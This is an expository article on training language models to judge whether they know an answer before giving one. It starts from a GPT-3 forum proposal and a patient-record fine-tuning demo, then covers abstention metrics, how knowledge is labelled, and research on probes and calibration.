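# Training language models to decide whether they know an answer before giving it

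## The proposal and the terms needed to discuss it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing to predict the next word, and anything it learns about the world is a by-product of learning to predict. If a user asks when a certain bridge opened, the model gives a likely continuation of the question. In most writing, a question like that is followed by a year. The most likely year is usually correct if the training text mentioned the bridge often. But even if the text hardly mentioned it, a year may still be more likely than an admission of ignorance, and the model gives that year in the same tone.

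A confident fabrication is a false answer stated as fact, with no sign of doubt. "Hallucination" and "confabulation" are more common terms, but people also use them for other faults. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Can GPT generate its own finetuning training data?*, one user gave an example from GPT-3, the model OpenAI introduced in 2020. The user asked which famous scientists were kittens. GPT-3 named Albert Einstein, Marie Curie and Isaac Newton, and when the user asked for a date, it dated Newton's time as a kitten to the 17th century.

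One possible remedy is to train the model to make a know-or-not decision first, a yes-or-no judgement on whether it can answer the question correctly. If it decides yes, it goes on to the answer step, where it produces the answer; otherwise it abstains, for example by saying "I don't know". The main questions are whether this reduces the number of confident fabrications and how many correct answers the model withholds as a result.

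### Questions and training methods

To answer a closed-book question, the model has only what it learned in training. "Who wrote this novel?" is closed-book if the user supplies only the question. For a document-based question, the user also supplies a text, such as a contract or a patient's chart, and wants the answer that the text contains. If the text doesn't contain the answer, the model can still fabricate one. MIT's *Large language models help decipher clinical notes* describes a possible case in which someone asks why a patient took a medication, the doctor's note gives no reason, and the model supplies the most common reason for taking that drug. That answer might be true of the patient, but the note doesn't support it, and a reader who trusts the output has no way to notice.

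Supervised fine-tuning is one of the two main ways developers change how a finished model responds. They write or collect pairs of a prompt and a desired response, then continue training the model on those pairs, which makes the desired responses more probable. If some of the examples follow a question with "I don't know", the model will start to produce that phrase after similar questions. In joint fine-tuning, developers further train one model both to decide whether it knows an answer and to give the answer.

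In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses instead of copying examples, a scoring rule rates each response, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess can never score worse than an abstention. A three-way reward removes this incentive to guess by ranking a correct answer above an abstention and an abstention above a wrong answer. With either training method, the developer still has to decide which questions the model should abstain on, and researchers disagree about what should count as knowing an answer.

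### The forum thread

The two-step idea appeared in this form on OpenAI's developer forum in the GPT-3 period, in a thread titled *Can you stop it from making up sources?* An educator started the thread by passing on a question from Twitter about whether anyone could train GPT-3 not to invent references. The educator had mixed feelings about fixing the problem, because teachers were using fake references to catch essays that students had generated. The opening post also included a guess at a solution, which was to show GPT-3 examples where no references were available and the completion offered none. This is supervised fine-tuning on abstention, but without a separate step in which the model first decides whether it knows the answer.

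David Shapiro, who makes video tutorials about GPT-3, replied by calling the fault confabulation, after the psychiatric term for false memories produced with no intent to deceive. He argued that GPT-3 does not know what it does and does not know, whereas human brains produce specific signals when we know something. He concluded that users would have to tolerate the problem for now, but another participant reported that strict instructions to use only the supplied sources worked pretty well.

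Shapiro then posted the proposal, which splits the work into two tasks: "Do I actually know this information? Y/N" and "If I have the information, what is the answer?" He added that one of his videos showed how he had fine-tuned both into a single step. A one-pass model like this produces the decision and the answer in one generation. The obvious alternative is to query a model twice.

Shapiro's two posts are in tension. If GPT-3 has no access to the state of its own knowledge, then fine-tuning it to print Y or N teaches it a format, and the letter carries no information about the particular question. The letter can be informative only if the earlier diagnosis was too strong. The whole proposal depends on whether the letter is informative, an empirical question that nobody in the thread took up.

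The post also leaves out where the Y and N labels in the training data should come from, which is understandable in a few lines on a forum. Later researchers trained both steps with far more care, mostly independently of this thread.

### The demonstration on patient records

A scientist who wanted to use GPT-3 for research later joined *Can you stop it from making up sources?*, looked for the video and found that Shapiro had made it private, so which video he had linked is an inference. The best candidate is the one Shapiro posted on 20 May 2022, under the username daveshapautomator, in *Finetuning multiple tasks and reduce confabulation and hallucination to answer medical questions*. The descriptions match closely. The chapter list of Shapiro's *Fine-Tune Multiple Cognitive Tasks with GPT-3 on Medical Texts and Reduce Hallucination* includes a chapter on fine-tuning a model "to do two cognitive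 tasks at once", and Shapiro later wrote that he had made the video mostly to prove that two steps could become one.

The proposal arose from a phone call about a care app. The app was supposed to work out which medications a person was currently taking from the many notes that accumulate when several doctors and relatives look after someone. According to Shapiro, GPT-3 would list medications whether or not they appeared in the notes.

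A viewer set out the procedure step by step in *Can GPT generate its own finetuning training data?* Shapiro started with the records of 200 patients as text files. He found prompts that extracted a list of medications and a diagnosis or prognosis from a record, and ran them on every record with text-davinci-002, a large GPT-3 model that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. He then used the outputs as training examples for a new model based on Curie, a much smaller member of the GPT-3 family. OpenAI did not publish the models' sizes, but *How to Finetune GPT3* puts Curie at roughly 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and Davinci, the largest, at 175 billion.

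Shapiro reported no measured result. Neither the forum discussion nor the chapter list gives a fabrication rate for the fine-tuned model or the original. In their argument, the viewer had the stronger case on method, because Shapiro had spot-checked his model on a record that was also in its training data. Even a good output would have shown little about new patients. The viewer also compared a saved output from plain Davinci with the fine-tuned model's answer on the same record, and thought plain Davinci had fabricated less. This is weak evidence too, since it covers only one record and the viewer was annoyed by then.

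Shapiro conceded the poor performance and blamed it on Curie and the small number of samples. He wrote that Curie would do as well as Davinci with two or three times as many samples and a better stop marker. He offered no test of this, and the last chapter of his own video is titled "The ineffectiveness of curie with more training data", which weakens the claim.

A more basic difficulty with the design is that a student model trained on a teacher model's outputs also learns the teacher's fabrications. If text-davinci-002 added a drug that was not in a patient's record, that drug counted as part of a correct response in training. Someone has to find and remove such cases. Shapiro said that he had deleted aberrant outputs, but the viewer couldn't find where he did so in the video. Shapiro also said in his defence that he had aimed for consistency, not accuracy, but a model that leaves out the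 same drug every time is consistent and still useless in a care app.

The demonstration is evidence that someone fine-tuned a small model to handle two tasks in one generation, but it provides no evidence about fabrication.

It also addressed a different problem from the one raised in the forum. The educator was worried about references that GPT-3 produced from memory, which is a closed-book problem. Shapiro's model was given a patient record, so "Do I know this?" amounted to "Is this in the record?" A chapter on predicting "whether or not medications were prescribed" fits that reading.

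Any careful reader can check whether a record mentions a prescription, and the right label is the same for every model. When the question is who wrote an obscure paper, the right label depends on whether the model being trained can answer it. Davinci might succeed where Curie fails, so a Y that is right for Davinci would be wrong for Curie. Shapiro's shortcut of training Curie on a larger model's outputs is therefore defensible for patient records, given some checking. On closed-book questions, it would train Curie to output Y even when only the larger model can answer. Shapiro did not measure success on documents, and such success would be little evidence that the method works for facts recalled from memory.

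### Counting the outcomes

When a model can abstain, each question has three possible outcomes: a correct answer, a wrong answer or an abstention. A single accuracy figure can't describe all three, as an invented example shows.

A model that answers all of 100 questions might get 60 right and 40 wrong. With a know-or-not decision before each answer, the model answers only when the decision is yes. If the decision is yes for 90% of the 60 questions the model would get right and 25% of the 40 it would get wrong, the model gives 54 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, and abstains on 36 questions. Thirty of those abstentions prevent errors. The other 6 are over-refusals, which are abstentions on questions the model would have answered correctly.

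Coverage is the share of all questions that the model answers, here 64%. Of its 64 answers, 54 are correct, or 84%, up from 60%. Wrong answers have fallen from 40 to 10, and correct ones from 60 to 54.

Any model that answers less often will make fewer errors, so the fair comparison is with a model that refuses the same number of questions, chosen at random. Refusing 36 of the 100 this way would leave about 38 correct answers and 26 wrong ones.

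| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| Know-or-not decision | 54 | 10 | 36 | 84% |
| Refuses 36 at random | about 38 | about 26 | 36 | about 60% |

Refusing questions at random removes about 14 errors without any self-knowledge. Only the further drop, from about 26 wrong answers to 10, reflects skill in choosing which questions to refuse. Random refusal also loses about 22 correct answers, compared with 6 when the model decides.

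Let *a* be the share of questions that the model would get right if it always answered. Let *r* be the share of those questions that get a yes, and *w* the share of the remaining questions that get a yes. Coverage is then *ar* + (1 − *a*)*w*, and the correct share of the answers given is *ar* divided by coverage. This share is higher than *a* exactly when *r* is greater than *w*. If a model abstains equally often on questions it would get right and questions it would get wrong, *r* equals *w*, so abstaining more often does not raise the correct share above *a*.

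A fall in wrong answers is therefore a sign of self-knowledge only if it is larger than the fall that random refusal would produce. Even a larger fall isn't conclusive. A model might learn that questions about minor politicians are hard for everyone and refuse them all, which would raise its score without any judgement about what it has learned itself.

Whether avoiding 30 errors is worth losing 6 correct answers depends on how harmful an error is. If a correct answer scores one point, an abstention zero and a wrong answer minus *k*, the model that answers everything scores 60 − 40*k* and the one with the know-or-not decision scores 54 − 10*k*. The second score is higher when *k* exceeds 0.2, meaning that a wrong answer does more than a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good. Random refusal beats answering everything only when *k* exceeds 1.5, and a model that never answered would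 then beat both.

An over-refusal rate is ambiguous unless its denominator is stated. The 6 over-refusals in the example are 6% of all questions, 10% of the questions the model would have answered correctly and 17% of the abstentions.

The example also assumes that training adds a decision before each answer without changing the answers. Joint fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which may change its answers too. If a model gave 60 correct answers before training and gives 50 afterwards, it may have refused the other 10 questions, or it may now get some of them wrong. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to make the fine-tuned model answer the questions it refused and count how many it gets right.

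## What counts as knowing an answer, and what training on unknown answers does

To train a model to decide whether it knows an answer, a developer needs thousands of questions, each labeled yes or no. The right labels depend on what that model knows, so the developer has to ask it the questions and judge from its answers.

### Tests for knowledge

The test that takes the least compute is to ask the question once and label it yes if the model's answer matches a reference answer. But a model usually picks each next word at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has learned, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. If the model is right on half of its runs, the label is equally likely to be yes or no, and two copies of the question could enter the training data with opposite labels. Even a question that the model gets right 80% of the time is labeled no on one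 run in five.

Asking each question several times and taking the share of correct answers reduces this noise. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, drew 12 answers to each trivia question and treated the question as unfamiliar if more than 6 were wrong. If the 12 answers are independent, a question that the model gets right 80% of the time gets the wrong label about 0.4% of the time. Labels stay noisy for questions near the cut-off. A question that the model gets right half the time is labelled familiar 61% of the time, which is above 50% only because a tie counts as familiar.

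Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used a finer scale. They asked PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, short factual questions built from the Wikidata database. They asked each question ten times, each time after a different set of four solved examples. For each prompt they recorded 16 random answers and the greedy answer, which the model gives when it always picks the most probable next word. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the questions into four categories.

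| Category | Definition | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Greedy answer correct under all ten prompts | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Greedy answer correct under some prompts | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | Greedy answer never correct, but at least one random answer is | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
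| Unknown | No correct answer at all | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

A question counts as Unknown only if all 170 of the model's answers are wrong, so the label depends heavily on how many answers the researchers collect. If the model answers a question correctly on 2% of random runs, the chance of getting at least one correct answer is 96% with 160 random answers but about 10% with 5. The Unknown label did pick out facts that the model lacked, though. After Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on other questions, its accuracy on Unknown ones never exceeded 3.2%.

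*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) used only six answers per question, one greedy and five random, from each of three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models gave no correct answer to about 30% of the questions in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and about 62% of those in Natural Questions, a set of search queries. They were right all six times on about 66% of TriviaQA and 31% to 35% of Natural Questions. Only 3% to 5% of questions fell in between, compared with 40% in the two middle categories of Gekhman and colleagues. The question sets differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a model also has far fewer chances to give both right and wrong answers when it answers only six times.

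The labels differed between models too. Of the TriviaQA questions labeled known for at least one of two models, about 82% were labeled known for both. On Natural Questions, the overlap was about 64%. A developer who uses labels from another model of similar size will therefore get many of them wrong.

Both groups accepted an answer only if it matched the reference exactly, so a correct paraphrase could be marked wrong. More sampling won't remove this kind of error. Gekhman and colleagues read 100 answers that had failed to match and found that 90 were wrong. Simhi and colleagues read 40 and found one that should have been accepted.

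For many questions there is no reference answer to compare with. A developer can then measure how far the model's answers agree with each other. The usual measure is entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of samples that give a particular answer, and the sum runs over the different answers. If ten samples split 9 to 1, the entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits. A 5 to 5 split gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit. Ten identical answers give 0 bits, and ten different ones give 3.3. The developer first has to group answers that mean the same thing, since "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" would otherwise count as different answers. Entropy also doesn't measure correctness, so a 9 to 1 split gives 0.47 bits whether the nine matching answers are right or the other one is.

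### Hard cases

A lucky guess can pass any of these tests. When Gekhman and colleagues asked a model what Scott McGrew did for a living, its greedy answers included film director and actor, and its randomly sampled answers included musician and the correct answer, journalist. A model that keeps guessing common occupations will eventually guess journalist, and their rule then counts the fact as weakly known. A stricter cut-off excludes these occasional correct guesses, but not a guess that is the same every time. If a model answers "actor" for every unfamiliar name, all 170 of its answers will be correct whenever the person is an actor.

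A milder effect may be present in their data, where the model may infer some answers from names. About 56% of questions asking which country a place is in were HighlyKnown, compared with 5% of questions asking where a person was born. The model may have seen more text about countries, but a place's name also often suggests its country. Whether the model recalls or infers the answer hardly matters for the know-or-not decision, because a reliably correct inference is worth giving to the user.

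A false belief that the model holds consistently is more dangerous. If all ten samples name the same wrong author, any comparison with a reference answer marks the question as unknown, but agreement marks it as known because the entropy is zero. Labels based on agreement alone would train the model to print Y just before confidently giving a wrong answer.

A model may answer a question correctly with one prompt and incorrectly with another. PaLM 2-S gave the capital of Toledo District as Punta Gorda or Belmopan, depending on which solved examples preceded the question. Simhi and colleagues took questions that models had answered correctly six times out of six and asked them again with different prompts. The models got between 4% and 14% wrong, and even an instruction to be accurate could cause an error. After such an instruction, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for the national animal of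 Greenland from polar bear to Arctic fox.

To check that the models still held these facts, Simhi and colleagues shifted the models' internal activations towards the pattern typical of correct answers. On TriviaQA this corrected 13% to 21% of such errors, compared with 5% to 7% of errors on questions that the model had never got right. The difference supports the labels, although most errors in both groups remained uncorrected. Labels of this kind apply to a question under a particular prompt, so developers should collect them using the prompts that the finished model will be given.

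A question with a false premise has no answer to know. If a model is asked when Isaac Newton was a kitten and all ten sampled answers are "the 17th century", a test based on agreement will count the answer as known. Counting it as unknown is only a little better, since "I don't know" implies that there was a date. The model should reject the premise, but a yes-or-no decision doesn't allow for that unless the developer makes the rejection the reference answer.

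When the model is given a document, closed-book tests can give the wrong label. For the doctor's note that gives no reason for a prescription, the correct decision is no even if the model knows what the drug is usually for, so the label has to come from the note. Gekhman and colleagues distinguish errors of fact from errors against a supplied text, and study only errors of fact.

### The argument that unknown answers teach guessing

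People write most fine-tuning answers without considering what the model knows, so the answers can include facts it doesn't know. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni et al., 2025) gives an example from LIMA, a small, well-regarded fine-tuning dataset. One response cites "(Klämbt, 2009)" for a claim about the migration of glial cells in the brain, a reference that few models are likely to have learned.

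Leo Gao in 2021 and John Schulman in 2023, among others, argued that training on such answers teaches a model to make things up. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, illustrate the argument with the question "When was John Estes born?" and the training answer 1987. It has four premises:

1. Fine-tuning data contain answers that the model does not know.
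2. The model can't recall such an answer, so it reduces its training error by learning what sort of answer to give, such as a plausible birth year.
3. It then does the same with new questions that it can't answer.
4. If the training answer had been "I don't know", abstention would have carried over instead.

Few would dispute that the training data contain answers the model doesn't know. Experiments have to determine whether learning to guess on these examples extends to new questions, and whether learning to abstain would too.

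### How models respond to unfamiliar questions

Kang and colleagues turned the argument into a precise prediction, that a model should answer new unfamiliar questions with the same guess it learned to give for unfamiliar questions in training. If a model has no information about the answers to a group of training questions, it minimises its average error by giving them all the same guess. In supervised fine-tuning, this guess matches the mix of answers in the group. Suppose the answers to the unfamiliar questions in a multiple-choice exam are half B and half C. Putting 50% on each gives an average error of 1 bit (the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer). Spreading the guess evenly over A to D gives an error of 2 bits, so training favours B and C.

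They tested this on Llama 2 7B with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. One version of the training data spread the answers to unfamiliar questions evenly over the four letters, and the other used only B and C. Both versions spread the answers to familiar questions evenly. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread and the second model's approached half B and half C. The training data differed only in the unfamiliar examples, so those examples must account for the difference in predictions.

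The TriviaQA experiment by Kang and colleagues bears more directly on abstention. One model, trained only on true answers, gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. Another, trained with "I don't know" in place of the answers to unfamiliar questions, abstained more as questions became less familiar. A third was trained with the same number of "I don't know" answers attached to random questions, and it abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. The test for what a model knows is therefore important, because the "I don't know" labels taught the model when to abstain only if they were attached to the right questions.

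Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. When the reward was 2 for a correct answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or an abstention, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When the reward for an abstention was 0, it abstained. This is because a guess with probability *p* of being right earns an average reward of 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 3, which is higher than −3 whenever *p* is above 0, but higher than 0 only when *p* is above 0.6.

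The experiments are clean, but they used one fairly small model on narrow tasks. Many real questions are also partly familiar, and Kang and colleagues note that their theory covers only wholly unfamiliar ones.

Gekhman and colleagues tested this relabelling by fine-tuning PaLM 2-S on half Known and half Unknown questions, with "I don't know" as the answer to the Unknown ones. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per 100 questions, that is about 36 correct answers and 22 wrong ones, compared with 43 correct and 57 wrong for the model trained on the true answers. Refusing the same number of questions at random would have left about 25 correct and 33 wrong, so the model had some skill in choosing which questions to refuse. It avoided about 35 errors and lost about 7 correct answers, though we can't tell from these figures whether it refused those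 7 questions or now got them wrong.

### Damage to facts that the model knew

In their main experiment, Gekhman and colleagues studied a different harm, the loss of facts the model already had. They fixed the training set at 6,142 questions, varied the share of Unknown ones and tested on separate questions, so that any correct answer had to come from the model's original training. The model learned the Unknown examples slowly. Test accuracy was usually highest after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the Known examples but few of the Unknown ones. At that point, including the Unknown examples in the training set made almost no difference to accuracy.

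After 50 passes the model had learned all its training examples, and accuracy with a half-and-half mixture had fallen from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8%. With Unknown examples only, it fell from 37.5% to 25.8% overall and from 95.6% to 55.8% on HighlyKnown test questions. Training only on MaybeKnown examples gave higher overall accuracy than training only on HighlyKnown ones (43.6% against 40.5%), mainly because the model became better at recalling facts that it held less firmly.

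A straight line described the pattern well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*

*K* and *U* are the Known and Unknown examples that the model has learned, as fractions of the training set. Learning Unknown examples that make up a tenth of the set is therefore associated with a loss of about 0.8 percentage points. On seven kinds of question absent from the training data, the slopes were smaller (3.2 and −3.0) but had the same signs. For example, learning the locations of obscure places made the model worse at naming the founders of organisations. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without grounds.

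The measurements don't fully support that conclusion. If a model gets a question wrong that it used to answer correctly, it may have learned to guess, or training on new facts may have damaged its knowledge of the old one. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledged both possibilities but did not determine which was responsible.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested whether training on unknown answers does harm by teaching a general habit of guessing. They first reproduced the harm in a small Qwen model, which lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy on known facts outside the training set after training on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. They then trained the model on invented places assigned to real countries. Some places had names that resemble real ones, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others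 had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds completely, but a million name-like places lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points, while the identifiers never lowered it by more than 4. A general habit of guessing should have caused similar harm in both cases.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by interference. In their account, a model stores facts as associations in one shared set of weights, so teaching it that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for other places, in proportion to how similar their internal representations are to Bergadena's. Milan is similar enough for "Greece" to overtake "Italy", but hardly any real place resembles a random identifier. A graded version of the experiment is consistent with this account. With 10,000 new facts, the losses fell from 10.3 points to 7.2, 3.8 and 2.1 as the names looked less like real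 ones, in the same order as their similarity to real cities.

Interference is now the better explanation for the lost facts, though identifiers look so odd that a habit of guessing might stay confined to them. This does not contradict the findings of Kang and colleagues, because Kaplan and colleagues counted errors only on questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning. On questions the model never could answer, the unfamiliar training examples do seem to set the pattern for its responses.

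Interference is also avoidable. When Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model for moving away from its earlier output probabilities, the accuracy loss shrank from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned the new facts. When they updated only the attention layers, which pass information between words, the model learned about 1% of the new facts and kept 93% accuracy on the old ones. Joint fine-tuning doesn't need to teach new facts, so updating only the attention layers looks attractive for it.

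### Keeping unfamiliar facts out of fine-tuning

If unfamiliar facts in the training data do the harm, removing them should make a model more truthful. Wu and colleagues tried this on long responses with a method called UNIT. They split each response into separate claims and measured how uncertain the model was about each one. For every word in a claim, they took the alternatives to which the model gave high probability and used a second model to identify which ones meant the same thing as the word and which ones contradicted it. The word's score is the total probability of the same-meaning alternatives divided by the total probability of both groups. For example, if "France" has 60% and other countries have 20%, the score is 0.75. The claim's uncertainty is one minus the product of its words' scores. Wu and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the responses without the most uncertain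 quarter of all claims.

Truthfulness rose in all 16 combinations of model and training data. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on the full set of expert-style answers, the share of correct claims in biographies rose from 50% to 71%. The larger Qwen2.5-14B gained about 5 points from the same treatment. These models had made only three passes through the data, so stopping early protects less completely than the results of Gekhman and colleagues might suggest.

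Some of the gain may come from saying less. The Llama models became less informative in every setting, as judged by GPT-4o, and a model that gives fewer details has fewer chances to be wrong. But some of the Qwen models became both more truthful and more informative, which brevity can't explain.

Liu and colleagues kept the unfamiliar facts but taught them to the model first. Their method, Prereq-Tune, stores the facts in a removable set of extra weights, then freezes that set and leaves it in place while training a second set to write biographies or answer questions. The model therefore already contains the facts for every answer it is trained to give. After this training, the researchers discard the first set. In one version, all the people in the training biographies were invented.

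On biographies of real people, Llama-3-8B trained in this way got 45.3% of its claims right, against 32.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on real biographies. When Liu and colleagues used the invented biographies without the first stage, accuracy was 15.4%. The comparison is strong evidence that accuracy depends on whether the model knows the facts when it learns the task. The Prereq-Tune model also made fewer claims per biography (16.0 against 20.8), but it was still more accurate when Liu and colleagues compared models that made similar numbers of claims. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the gain over ordinary fine-tuning was only 1.5 points.

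Prereq-Tune cannot show whether guessing or interference is the cause, because discarding the first set of weights removes both the incentive to guess and most of the new associations that could interfere with old ones. Without those weights, the model answered 4% of questions about the invented training facts, compared with 58% after plain fine-tuning on them.

Liu and colleagues also trained a version of Prereq-Tune that can abstain. They compared it with a model trained in the style of R-Tuning, an earlier method that teaches a model to express uncertainty on real questions it can't answer. On unknown questions, the two abstained about equally often, 85.6% of the time for Prereq-Tune and 85.3% for the R-Tuning model. On known questions, Prereq-Tune answered correctly 54.9% of the time, compared with 53.2% for the R-Tuning model. Both still mistakenly abstained on about a third of the known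 questions, 33.6% for Prereq-Tune and 35.5% for the R-Tuning model.

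## Whether a model can judge its knowledge before it answers

Shapiro's Y or N depends on a signal inside the model that separates the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong. He doubted that GPT-3 had one, and earlier research gave his doubt some support. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) tested three older models, T5, BART and GPT-2, and found that they were poorly calibrated. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right, and likewise at other levels.

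### Telling GPT-3 to reject nonsense

GPT-3 answered absurd questions as readily as sensible ones. When Kevin Lacker gave it an informal Turing test, it answered that the sun has one eye. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI then found that a short introduction helped. The introduction described a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and included two examples of nonsense.

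*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* tested a longer version of this prompt on 51 questions. GPT-3 rejected 14 of the 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of the 36 sensible ones. Five of the seven mistaken rejections were questions that nobody could be expected to answer, such as what Cleopatra ate on the day she met Caesar.

These scores overstate how well the method works, because GPT-3 was partly matching the wording of the examples. It first rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", apparently because every example beginning with "How" was nonsense, and accepted the question once the prompt included two sensible "How" questions. The prompt also listed "How do you sporkle a morgle?" as nonsense, and GPT-3 then rejected "How do you spackle a wall?" It rejected six of eight such rewrites of nonsense questions into sensible ones, none of which count towards the 36.

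A model can also recognise that a question is sensible without knowing the answer. GPT-3 judged all six questions about physical impossibilities to be sensible but got four of them wrong, saying, for example, that a human can ride a mouse.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was distinguishing ordinary questions from unusual ones, regardless of whether they made sense. Davis (2022) tested this with a prompt that allowed three responses: the answer, "I don't know" for a meaningful question that GPT-3 couldn't answer, and "yo be real" for nonsense. The prompt gave one example of each. He asked GPT-3 roughly 25 questions and reported all of them.

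GPT-3 rejected some odd but meaningful questions, including whether there are as many muses as planets and whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. It replied "I don't know" when Davis asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. It answered only seven questions and got five right. In one of its errors, it said a solar eclipse would be visible in Buffalo on 7 April 2024, although it also correctly said one would be visible there on 8 April.

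Davis concluded that GPT-3 did better than chance in a very small sample but was not reliable. He also complained that it abstained on easy questions. But when he put some of the same questions to GPT-3 with a prompt that didn't offer "I don't know", it answered wrongly where it had previously abstained. GPT-3 couldn't answer these questions, at least with that prompt, even though they were easy for a person, so abstaining on them was not over-refusal. These abstentions are slight evidence that GPT-3 had some signal of whether it knew the answer.

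### Training a model to predict its own success

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, published in summer 2022, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer, from the question alone. They made the labels by sampling 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were correct, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so the best prediction for that question was 67%. They added a small output unit that produced the estimate after the last word of the question, and trained it together with the whole model. The largest model had 52 billion parameters.

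The estimates were scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen known question gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unknown one, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A yes-or-no classifier that labels 90% of known questions and 25% of unknown ones as known has an AUROC of 0.825.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on all tasks except GSM8K |
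|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

On new trivia questions, the model's estimates were well calibrated and did well at separating questions it could answer from those it couldn't. When the model was trained only on trivia, its estimates also ranked arithmetic problems well by how likely it was to solve them, but they were little better than guessing on story completion.

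Calibration transferred worse than ranking, which is a problem because deciding whether to answer requires a cut-off, such as answering whenever the estimate exceeds 50%. On story completion, the trivia-trained model gave low estimates to everything, so it would have refused nearly every question, including those it could answer. Its average squared error was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always estimating 50%. On school maths problems, the trivia-trained model was mostly underconfident, and the model trained on four tasks was overconfident. With the same cut-off, the first would therefore refuse too often and the second would fabricate answers.

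Kadavath and colleagues also tried a version closer to Shapiro's, in which the model wrote its confidence as a percentage. They hoped a few examples in the prompt would help this version handle new tasks, but early experiments showed no major gain, so they continued with the separate output unit. Their main results are evidence that a model can learn to predict its success from the question, but they don't establish that it can put the prediction into words equally well.

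To check whether the estimates reflected only how hard the questions were in general, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same design but different training text. On the trivia questions that only A got right, A's average estimate was 46% and B's was 41%. On those that only B got right, B's average was 48% and A's was 41%. The estimates did reflect each model's own knowledge, but the gaps between the models were only 5 to 7 percentage points.

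They then trained each model to predict the other's success. Model B predicted B's success better than model A did (0.872 against 0.846), but the two predicted A's success equally well (both 0.863). The models therefore learned mostly how hard questions are in general, and only a small part of what they learned was specific to the model.

### Probes that read only the question

Because Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole model, training may have created the signal they measured. Later researchers have left the model unchanged and trained a separate predictor, called a linear probe, on its activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes each word. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, so it can detect only information that is already present in a simple form.

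In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), the researchers feed a question to the model and stop before it produces any output. They train one probe for each layer and each position after the end of the question, choose the best, and run it on the test questions only once. For comparison, they also train a predictor whose only input is the number of words in the prompt, since longer questions may simply be harder.

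*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained such probes on general trivia, using three families of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes predicted which questions the models would answer correctly, both on new trivia and on several other sets of knowledge questions. Their predictions were better than those based on the models' stated confidence or made without access to the activations.

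Some of the models sometimes replied "I don't know" without special training, and these replies correlated strongly with low probe scores. The probes outperformed the models' stated confidence, which suggests that stated confidence reflects only part of the information available inside a model. Training could therefore improve how well a model decides whether it knows an answer.

### Features for known and unknown names

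A probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but the model may not use it. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested this with Gemma 2, a family of open Google models. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

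They then used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature, they subtracted the share of unknown names on which it was active from the share of known names. The features that best separated known from unknown names did so for all four kinds of name and were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on "Michael Joordan". They also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training. The features for unknown names were active more often on these titles, and those for known names less often.

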